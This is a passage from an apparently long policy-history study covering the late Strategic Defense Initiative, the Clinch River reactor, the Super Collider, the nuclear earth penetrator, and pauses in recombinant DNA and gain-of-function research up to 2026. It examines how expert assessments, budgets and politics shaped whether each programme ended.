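The programme's official goals narrowed in stages. In 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set a minimum requirement for the first phase. According to Holmes, it had to destroy 30% of the warheads in a massive Soviet attack, which meant that 7,000 out of 10,000 would get through. The first phase was meant to leave Soviet planners unsure which American missiles and command posts they could destroy. SDIO still described a "thoroughly effective" defence as the long-term aim, but Abrahamson told the Office in July 1987 that Reagan had never embraced the idea of a leakproof shield.

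After communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, President George H. W. Bush ordered an independent review, which reported in March 1990. It recommended concentrating on defence against small attacks, such as an accidental launch or a strike by a country with a few missiles, and doing more to protect soldiers and allies from shorter-range missiles. Bush adopted this plan in January 1991, while Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Several senators visiting Tel Aviv had to use a bomb shelter during one attack. Later that year Congress passed the Missile Defense Act, which called for defences against shorter-range missiles and a first site to defend the United States against limited attacks.

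This enthusiasm soon faded. Cooper (1992), in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, complained that some senators wanted to cut his $5.4 billion request to $3.3 billion. He attributed this partly to a reduced sense of urgency, since the director of central intelligence had testified that no new country was likely to threaten the continental United States with missiles for ten years.

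Cooper also blamed the Congressional Budget Office, whose analysts had suggested that the country could still have its first site in 2002 for about half the planned money and with less risk. He called their work a "misleading masquerade for serious analysis" and said they had got his schedule wrong. Cooper was defending his own budget, but his anger is still good evidence that the analysis mattered. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, the budget analysts had given senators a specific, costed alternative, which the senators used.

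On 13 May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, announced "the end of the Star Wars era", the Roanoke Times reported. He said the Soviet threat that the space weapons were meant to counter had "receded to the vanishing point". SDIO became the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, and its first priority was now defence against shorter-range missiles. The new administration also cut planned spending for 1994 to 1999 by about half.

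The reorganisation changed less than Aspin's words suggested. The Heritage Foundation's *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception* and the Christian Science Monitor's *'Star Wars': New Name, Old Challenges* both pointed out that the programme had already moved away from Reagan's goal. Aspin did abandon the programme's best-known aim, but work on defending the country continued as the second priority.

### How much the assessments changed

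The votes do not suggest that any single assessment had a large effect. Congress was already refusing about a fifth of the request in 1984, and it approved a larger share after the Office's 1988 report than before it, partly because the administration had reduced its 1989 request from a planned $6.3 billion to $4.5 billion. The sharpest cut came in 1990, when the Soviet threat was fading and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Spending recovered after the Gulf War.

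The budget squeeze probably explains much of the steady cutting in the 1980s. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding* reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee had voted 26 to 1 for $3.4 billion of the $4.8 billion request. A majority that large must have included many senators who supported the research but not its planned growth. Cooper and Abrahamson calculated that from 1984 to 1988 Congress provided only slightly more than the Pentagon had planned to spend on the same technologies before SDI existed. If they were right, Congress paid for the existing research and refused most of the acceleration. However, they had a reason to say so, because it made SDI appear to cost almost nothing extra.

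The treaty allowed laboratory research on any kind of missile defence but banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that a broader reading of the treaty would allow such tests. Congress did not accept this, and from 1987 it refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. This restriction delayed experiments that might have settled some of the technical arguments, but it did not require cuts to the research budget.

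The Soviet collapse best explains why the original mission disappeared. Lang (2018), an Army historian, writes in *SMDC History* that it "sealed the fate" of Star Wars. But in 1987, when the Soviet Union still looked permanent, the Joint Chiefs had already accepted a first phase that would miss most Soviet warheads. Technical limits are the most likely reason for lowering the goal. Outside assessors had helped to make those limits public, although SDIO's own engineers also knew about them.

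It is also difficult to credit the Physical Society with the programme's move away from lasers. By Hale's figures, the share of SDI's weapons money going to weapons that work by collision rose from 38% in 1984 to 46% in 1987, mostly before the physicists published. The physicists' forecast was good, though. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) found that SDIO had allocated $4.9 billion to lasers and particle beams over nine years and that progress had been slower than expected. SDIO estimated that it needed another four years and $777 million before it could decide whether to demonstrate several of these weapons as complete systems, and it requested $103 million for 1994.

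Technical advice had its clearest effect on the design of the software. SDIO adopted the decentralised approach that the Eastport group had recommended, and Brilliant Pebbles took it further. The group worked for SDIO and offered a way to continue the programme, so SDIO had good reason to accept its advice. Parnas had told SDIO that no design would be trustworthy enough, and SDIO continued the programme without him.

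Supporters later argued that SDI had been worthwhile whether or not it would have worked. Cooper and Abrahamson quoted former Soviet officials who said it had hastened the end of the Cold War, and they counted later cuts in American defence spending as a return on the $30 billion. Historians still disagree about how much SDI influenced Soviet leaders, who had many other reasons to want to end the arms race. But the programme had become valuable in negotiations before anyone knew whether the defence could work. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

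## Three programmes ended by votes on money, 1983 to 2005

Congress cut the budget request for the Strategic Defense Initiative every year but always funded part of it. But it refused all funding for the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983, the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 and a nuclear bomb for attacking deep bunkers in 2005. The collider is a useful test of whether cost alone can end a programme, because most of the physicists who assessed it thought its science was excellent.

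| | Clinch River reactor | Super Collider | Nuclear earth penetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that a power station could make more fuel than it used | Create particles too heavy for earlier accelerators | Destroy bunkers deep underground |
| Main technical question | Would uranium become scarce enough to justify it? | Could industry make thousands of precise magnets at an acceptable price? | Would burying the explosion spare civilians? |
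| Cost estimates | $400 million, then $699 million, then $3.6 billion | $3 to $4 billion, then $8.25 billion, then $11 billion | $45 million for a study, then $485 million over five years |
| Spent | About $1.7 billion | About $2 billion | Under $14 million by the Energy Department |
| Decision | Senate, 56 to 40, October 1983 | House, 282 to 143, October 1993 | House and Senate negotiators, October 2005 |

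### Breeding plutonium at Clinch River

Most reactors get their energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. But when an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which can. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium this way than it uses.

If a reactor gets 2.5 neutrons for each plutonium atom it uses up, one has to hit another plutonium atom to keep the reaction going, and one has to turn a uranium-238 atom into plutonium to replace the atom used. If the steel and coolant absorb 0.3, the remaining 0.2 can make extra fuel, so the reactor produces 1.2 plutonium atoms for each one it consumes. Plutonium gives off enough neutrons for this only when fast neutrons strike it. Water slows neutrons, so the Clinch River reactor, planned for a site near Oak Ridge,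 Tennessee, would have been cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode when it touches air or water.

Operators also have to separate the new plutonium from the spent fuel before they can use it. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal, but separated plutonium is much easier to handle, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

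A breeder saves uranium but costs more to build. If the extra construction costs $500 million and the owner pays 10% a year to finance it, the breeder has to save $50 million a year on uranium. An ordinary large reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so uranium would have to cost $250 a kilogram, or roughly $100 a pound, for the saving to cover the extra expense. Uranium peaked at a little over $40 a pound in the late 1970s and then fell. The case for breeders rested on forecasts of about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, which would have made uranium scarce.

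### The Ford-MITRE study

In March 1977 a group of about twenty scientists, economists and former officials published *Nuclear Power Issues and Choices*. It became known as the Ford-MITRE study because the Ford Foundation paid for it and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, administered it. Spurgeon Keeny, a former arms control official, chaired the group. The members included Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and George Rathjens, who had all criticised Safeguard, and none of them depended on the breeder's sponsors for pay or appointment.

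The group expected uranium to remain affordable into the next century. It saw little economic benefit in separating plutonium and a serious danger in spreading the practice. It therefore thought the government could cancel Clinch River without harming the long-term prospects of breeders.

These assessors had easy access to the president. Two of them had already joined Jimmy Carter's administration, Harold Brown as defence secretary and Joseph Nye at the State Department, working on nuclear proliferation. In April 1977 Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, and he tried to end Clinch River.

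Congress kept funding the reactor anyway, and Carter had little power to leave the money unspent. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) described a stalemate that had lasted since 1977. Carter objected that the reactor risked proliferation, that breeders were needed less, and that the design was obsolete, small and expensive. This time Congress rejected the experts' advice, as the president had with the supersonic airliner.

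The stalemate also made the project more expensive to stop. In 1979 the GAO estimated that closing it would leave the government owing between $152 million and $350 million. By 1981 the Energy Department's estimate was $248 million to $422 million, according to GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981).

### Environmentalists and fiscal conservatives

Ronald Reagan supported the reactor when he took office in 1981, as did Howard Baker of Tennessee, the new Senate majority leader, whose state would get the plant. But the opposition had broadened. Environmental groups still warned about plutonium, and they now had allies who did not object to nuclear power but thought companies should pay for a commercial reactor.

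By late 1982 the official cost estimate was $3.6 billion, compared with the $699 million Congress had authorised. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found no reason to dispute the figures for construction and major components, but noted that they left out the plutonium needed to fuel the reactor. An earlier GAO review (1982) called the assumed inflation rate of 8% a year speculative. Inflation explains only part of the fivefold growth in the estimate, because prices rising at 8% a year take nine years to double.

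The nuclear industry's contribution was another embarrassment. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, the industry had agreed in 1970 to pay more than half of an estimated $400 million, but its share had fallen to 3%. The League was campaigning against the reactor, so the 3% figure may be too low. But the total cost had grown ninefold since 1970, and taxpayers were clearly paying for most of the increase.

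In September 1982 the Senate rejected, by one vote, an attempt to end funding for the Clinch River reactor. *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), a Heritage Foundation paper, noted that three senators who disliked the project had been out of town. The House removed the money in December, but the Senate restored it by 49 votes to 48 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, 1982). Both groups opposed the reactor despite having little else in common, as the Heritage Foundation supported Reagan's missile defence and the League scored members of Congress on their environmental votes.

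Supporters then tried to raise private money. GAO's *Comments on a Plan for Obtaining Private Financing for the Clinch River* (1983) warned that the plan might save the government money in the short term but raise its total costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless proposed $2.5 billion for construction under a cost-sharing plan that the League of Conservation Voters called "bogus". On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to kill the proposal, on a motion by Gordon Humphrey, a conservative Republican from New Hampshire.

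The Ford-MITRE study helped the case against the Clinch River reactor but was not enough to end it. Its warning about plutonium persuaded Carter, but Reagan reversed his policy, and Congress kept funding the reactor for six years. The economic argument held up better because demand for electricity grew slowly and utilities cancelled reactors. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll treat Clinch River as a case in which local spending kept a project going after its economic justification had gone. If they are right, the technical case was available long before Congress was willing to act on it.

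France continued with a much larger breeder, Superphénix, and closed it in the late 1990s after technical trouble and high costs. In the United States, TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming with federal support, but it will run on enriched uranium and is not meant to breed plutonium. Congress also put reprocessing back in the budget in 2005, in the same bill that ended the nuclear earth penetrator.

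### The Super Collider's supporters

The Superconducting Super Collider would have collided two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas. The energy of a collision can turn into new particles, and heavier particles need more energy. Each beam would have had sixty times the energy of the collider then starting up at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, according to the encyclopedia entry *SSC*. Physicists particularly hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle their theory needed to explain how other particles get their mass.

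In 1983 the Energy Department's advisory panel on high-energy physics recommended building the collider. Its members knew the subject well, but most were particle physicists, whose field would benefit. Physicists in other fields were less enthusiastic. Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize winner who studied solids, told Congress that other research was at least as fundamental and more useful for the money. He questioned the collider's priority but did not claim it would fail.

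The technical doubts were mostly about the magnets that would steer the beams. In 1989 the designers decided that the opening through each magnet was too narrow to keep the beam stable, so they widened it from four centimetres to five, which would make the magnets more expensive. *Looking Back* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics, recalls that soon after President George H. W. Bush signed that year's funding into law, The Washington Post reported on its front page that technical problems could raise the total cost by 30%.

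The Congressional Budget Office had already warned Congress about the cost and described alternatives. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) recorded cost increases at earlier Energy Department accelerators. Its options included delaying the decision and joining CERN in building the smaller Large Hadron Collider.

### How the collider lost the House

In June 1992 the House voted 232 to 181 to stop the collider. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the margin surprised both sides, and that many members were responding to the federal deficit. The Senate saved the project that year. In November voters elected 110 new representatives, many of whom had promised to cut spending.

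The next June the House voted against the collider again, by 280 to 150. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who proposed the cut, said the vote was "about money, and a lot of it", as quoted in AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). The Senate voted 57 to 42 to continue, and negotiators from the two chambers kept the funding. The House overruled them on 19 October by 282 to 143, and the Senate gave in.

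The Senate's final vote was 89 to 11, but it was on a whole spending bill, so the 89 senators in favour did not necessarily oppose the collider. The bill redirected $640 million from construction to closing the project down. By then the project had cost about $2 billion, and crews had dug at least 11 miles of tunnel. The Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider* put the projected total at $11 billion.

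The collider shows that a programme can end without an adverse finding about its science, but not that cost alone is enough to end one. In the same week, the House spared NASA's space station by a single vote, although the station cost at least as much and many scientists thought its research was less valuable. The station's contracts were spread widely, and Europe, Japan and Canada were partners. By contrast, most of the twenty-five states that had competed for the collider lost much of their interest when Texas won, and the large foreign contributions the Energy Department had hoped for never arrived.

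Historians disagree about how much the project's own problems contributed to its cancellation. In *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000), Riordan emphasises the end of the Cold War, which changed what Congress thought science was for and how urgently it wanted to reduce the deficit. The historian Daniel Kevles had done the same. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb put more weight on rising costs, weak management and friction between the physicists and the engineers recruited from military industry.

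The Cold War explanation does not easily explain why the House treated the two projects differently, because the space station faced the same deficit and had also lost its old rival. The station did gain a new diplomatic purpose when Russia joined later in 1993. *Tunnel Visions* explains the difference better, though the spread of contracts probably mattered too.

The favourable assessment of the science therefore did not matter to most of the House. The project probably would not have ended without the findings about cost, since critics repeatedly cited its growing price and had few other arguments against it.

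CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the cancellation left the Large Hadron Collider as the only candidate for a new machine of this kind. CERN built it in Europe, in an existing 17-mile tunnel, with less powerful beams than the Texas design. The United States contributed $531 million to the project. In 2012, physicists announced that they had discovered the Higgs boson using the collider.

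### Why a buried bomb still spreads fallout

The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator was a plan to put an existing nuclear bomb in a very hard case, so it could burrow into rock before exploding. The Bush administration wanted to threaten bunkers that conventional bombs could not reach. Some people also hoped the ground would contain the explosion and spare civilians nearby.

Burial does help to destroy a bunker. A bomb that explodes on the surface sends much of its energy into the air, while one a few metres down sends far more into the ground as a shock wave. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study by the research arm of the National Academies, found that this reduces the explosive power needed by a factor of 15 to 25. A buried 300-kiloton bomb could do the work of about 6 megatons on the surface. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000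 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.)

Containing the explosion is much harder. An underground nuclear explosion vaporises rock and makes a ball of very hot, high-pressure gas. If there is too little rock above it, the gas throws soil, rock and radioactive debris into the air, and the wind spreads them as fallout. To contain a 300-kiloton explosion completely, engineers would have to place the bomb about 800 metres down and carefully seal the hole.

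The depth needed to contain an explosion grows roughly with the cube root of its power. If 300 kilotons needs 800 metres, one kiloton needs about 120 metres (800 ÷ 300^(1/3)). In medium-strength rock, the committee's example penetrator would reach 12 metres. That is a tenth of the depth needed for one kiloton, so it would contain only a thousandth of the power, or about one ton of TNT. Faster bombs would go a little deeper, but the impact might destroy them before they exploded.

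### The casualty comparisons

The National Research Council committee compared a 10-kiloton penetrator with a 250-kiloton surface bomb, which would send about the same shock to a bunker 70 metres down. It used Washington, D.C., as an example and assumed that everyone was outdoors. It estimated about 100,000 deaths and serious injuries from the penetrator and 800,000 from the surface bomb. Fallout would cause roughly three-quarters of the penetrator's casualties.

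For targets in cities, a penetrator reduced casualties by a factor of 2 to 10 compared with a surface bomb 25 times as powerful, and the reduction was larger in the countryside. All of this reduction came from using a smaller bomb. Bombs of equal power caused practically the same number of casualties whether they exploded on the surface or a few metres below it.

Wind and shelter also made a large difference to casualties. In one scenario, a 300-kiloton penetrator struck a command centre three kilometres from the middle of a city of 3 million people. Radiation sickness from fallout alone would have killed between 90,000 and 800,000 people, depending on the wind direction. Staying indoors could reduce total casualties in the city by up to a factor of four.

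Supporters could cite the study's findings that only nuclear weapons could destroy many important bunkers and that a penetrator would kill fewer people than a surface bomb. Opponents could cite its finding that an attack on a city might still cause a million or more casualties.

The committee was less independent than its conclusions might suggest. The front matter of the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* shows that the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, helped pay for the study. A Pentagon agency and Livermore, the laboratory working on the bomb, calculated the casualties. Still, the committee published results that undercut the hope that the explosion could be contained.

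### A budget table and a bargain

The study appeared in April 2005, months after Congress had first removed the programme's money. Robert Nelson, a physicist at Princeton, had already published its main point about fallout in 2001.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) budget projection may have done the programme more damage. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had described the programme as only a study, with a planned cost of $45 million. In early 2004 the NNSA's five-year projection showed $484.7 million if the work proceeded to development. The NNSA called the later figures placeholders, but they surprised even Pete Domenici, the New Mexico Republican who handled the programme's funding in the Senate and supported the research. According to AIP, a Congressional Research Service report that March heightened the controversy.

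Majorities in both chambers supported the weapon when they voted directly on it that year. The House rejected an amendment to move its money elsewhere by 214 votes to 204, and the Senate rejected a ban on the research by 55 to 42. But David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the NNSA, left the money out of his bill. His committee complained that new weapons distracted the laboratories from maintaining existing ones and hurt American efforts against proliferation.

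Hobson won the cut in a bargain over a much larger spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* reconstructs the deal from press reports. Domenici accepted the cut, and three projects at the weapons laboratories in his state received more money. The deal also gave extra funding to the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain.

In 2005 the administration asked for $4 million for the Energy Department's part of the study and $4.5 million for the Air Force's. Hobson refused again. The Senate kept the $4 million even after the Academies had reported, and rejected an attempt to delete it. On 25 October Domenici announced that the NNSA had dropped its request. But the agency itself said it had supported renaming the programme, because the tests would also help in designing conventional weapons, according to Boese in *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again*.

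History News Network's *Why Bush Abandoned the Plan for New Nukes* credits disarmament groups as well as Congress. The groups helped to make the weapon controversial, but Hobson's control of the spending bill better explains why the weapon lost its funding after winning the direct votes. Much of the wider argument was also about policy rather than physics. Medalia (2005) explains in *Bunker Busters* that people disagreed about whether the weapon would make nuclear war more likely or deter the actions that might lead to one. The Academies' finding therefore had little bearing on the decision, though earlier work on fallout had made it harder to present the weapon as clean.

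The same bill gave $50 million to a new effort to reprocess spent nuclear fuel, which Hobson also championed. Carter had postponed reprocessing because of the risk of proliferation, which was also part of Hobson's reason for stopping the weapon.

In October 2005 the Carnegie Endowment expected the second refusal to "effectively end" research on nuclear earth penetrators (*Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker-Buster*, 2005). Two decades later the Air Force is developing another nuclear weapon for deeply buried targets. *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress provided $39 million for it in fiscal year 2025 and $57 million in 2026. The Air Force is working on prototypes, a stage its part of the earlier programme never reached.

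## Biological research paused before it was assessed, 1974 to 2026

Work on the supersonic airliner, missile defence and the Super Collider continued while experts argued about them, and each year of argument made them more expensive to cancel. Biologists have several times stopped a type of experiment first and then worked out how to resume it. A pause holds up the researchers and the agencies that fund them, so they have a reason to want the assessment finished. Missing evidence also hurts them more, because a paused laboratory has to wait for it, whereas Boeing could keep designing its airliner while nobody knew what the exhaust would do to the atmosphere.

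### The letter of 1974

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues warned in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects.

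The eleven signers asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into a form that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signers acknowledged that they had little experimental evidence of danger and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

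The scientists who requested the moratorium were not independent assessors. Several, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique and were asking themselves to stop, which probably made the request easier for other biologists to accept. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all observed the moratorium.

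### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now wanted to end it without new restrictions. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists and universities could be sued over an accident, which helped to persuade doubters. Most participants agreed that research could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, though they thought a few experiments were still too dangerous to do.

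The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory that followed good safety practice, P3 added features such as controlled airflow and safety cabinets, and P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs.

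The guidelines also graded biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For the middle grade, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive an escape. A scientist could partly make up for a less secure room by using a weaker bacterium. DNA from monkeys or people was more likely to carry viruses that infect humans, so it needed either P4 with the middle grade or P3 with the strictest. DNA from frogs or fish needed only P2 with the middle grade. The guidelines still banned some work, such as copying the genes for potent toxins.

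After further research, infectious-disease experts came to agree that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonise the gut, and that adding a little foreign DNA would not make it infectious. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. The early precautions were stricter than necessary, but nobody knew that in 1974, and the rules were easy to loosen because they already set different levels of precaution. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the much-revised guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards. Responses to its *Request for Comment* (2026) are due by 19 October.

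Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar reduced the debate to laboratory safety. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. By asking only how to do the experiments safely, the scientists also assumed that the experiments should go ahead. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

I think the criticism is largely right about who made the decision. But 150 people could agree on an answer in four days probably because the question was narrow, and the organisers had no special expertise on the larger questions.

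### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Opponents included the Nobel Prize-winning biologist George Wald and Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

After two public hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. It also created a citizens' review board. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that none of the nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health. Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), told the council that he had rejected that mixture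 because it would set members against each other from the start.

The city asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, a question nearly as narrow as the one at Asilomar. The members spent more than 100 hours on it over about four months. They heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and held a debate in which the scientists questioned each other, with the board acting much like a jury.

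In January 1977 they recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with added requirements such as safety training for laboratory workers and representation for technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. The council made the recommendations law in February.

Time described the city's standards as only slightly stricter than NIH's. The board therefore changed the research very little, but its decision satisfied people whom the scientists' own rules had not. The Harvard Crimson reported that Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the dispute, were both impressed with its work. Harvard did not appoint the board's members, and they showed that people without scientific training could judge a technical dispute given enough time and access to experts who disagreed.

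### The funding pause of 2014

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered a bird flu virus, H5N1, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Flu researchers then agreed to a voluntary moratorium, which lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

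Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes what led to a wider pause. In the summer of 2014 one federal laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and another accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. Officials also found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storage room. In July Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, helped organise a meeting of about 20 people, again in Cambridge, who called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

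On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Agencies could exempt urgent work. The government planned to adopt a permanent policy and end the pause in less than a year.

NIH stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal flu had been put on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus.

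The government commissioned a risk and benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the eight-month study, which covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The firm compared each altered virus with its natural version. It found that most of the added accident risk came from a few kinds of experiment, such as making coronaviruses more transmissible or helping seasonal flu to evade people's existing immunity. Some research had clear practical uses. Vaccine makers, for example, needed flu viruses that grew well in eggs.

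NIH both funded the experiments and supervised Gryphon's study of them, so the study was less independent than it might have been. Critics also had little time to check it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and examined only the chapter on accidents.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, had helped design the study and used it to advise the government. The first finding of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016) was that gain-of-function studies differ in risk. The board wanted extra review for the small share of experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly dangerous to people.

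### Why the risk estimates were so far apart

Before the study, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated that a year of such research in one high-containment laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory implied one such accident in about 33 billion years.

Both sides estimated the risk of an outbreak by multiplying the chance that a worker would become infected by the chance that the infection would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby took their infection rate from records of many high-containment laboratories. Fouchier lowered his estimate for each of his laboratory's extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff and isolating anyone exposed.

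A hypothetical example shows how quickly such reductions multiply. If a laboratory has one infection every 500 years, and one infection in ten starts an outbreak, there will be one outbreak every 5,000 years on average. If vaccination then cuts the risk by a factor of 10, respirators by 100 and quarantine by 10, the estimate falls to one outbreak every 50 million years.

But this assumes that the precautions fail independently, as did the calculation for the three layers of missile defence. If they all fail together in 1% of cases, perhaps because a worker ignores the rules and hides an exposure, the estimated risk rises a hundredfold, back to about once in 500,000 years.

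There was also too little evidence to settle the argument, because infections were rare, laboratories did not report all of them, and few laboratories did this kind of work. The historical record was disputed too. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* cites Lipsitch's view that the flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 probably came from a Soviet or Chinese laboratory. Counting 1977 as an accident makes a pandemic from a laboratory look much more likely.

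Gryphon avoided the problem by estimating only relative risk. If an altered virus is five times as likely as the natural one to cause an outbreak, that is true whatever the accident rate. These estimates helped officials decide which experiments needed most attention. But a fivefold increase is serious if the starting risk is one in 5,000 and not if it is one in 33 billion, so officials could not decide from relative risk alone whether to allow any of the experiments.

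### The rules of 2017 and the order of 2025

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. An anonymous committee inside the department reviewed and approved two H5N1 projects, in the Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories that had started the controversy. The public learned of the approvals only when *Science* reported them. Officials then confirmed the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

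The system could also be slow. An anonymous scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened form of the Covid-19 virus. The team submitted its final documents in January 2024, and the committee rejected the proposal that July, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

President Biden's administration wrote broader rules that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered their replacement within 120 days and suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, says agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

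The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after it was due. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. If such a result is only possible, a new review body will advise the funding agency on whether the ban applies. The funding agencies will set up this body and some of its members will be officials, although the policy describes it as independent.

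Reactions were mixed. Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban and the flexibility to review borderline cases. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

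According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects cannot resume until both the review body, due by 18 October, and detailed guidance, due by 17 November, are in place.

| Pause | Expected end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | A meeting in early 1975 | 7 months |
| Cambridge, July 1976 | After 3 months | 7 months |
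| H5N1 flu, January 2012 | After 60 days | About a year |
| Federal funding, October 2014 | Within a year | 38 months |
| Federal funding, May 2025 | New policy within 120 days | 17 months by October 2026, and continuing |

Only the first of these pauses ended on time. Researchers lose work and sometimes careers when a pause overruns, but the officials who control it lose much less. That may be why the two federal pauses lasted longest, although the flu researchers' voluntary pause also ran well past its planned end.

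### Private and foreign laboratories

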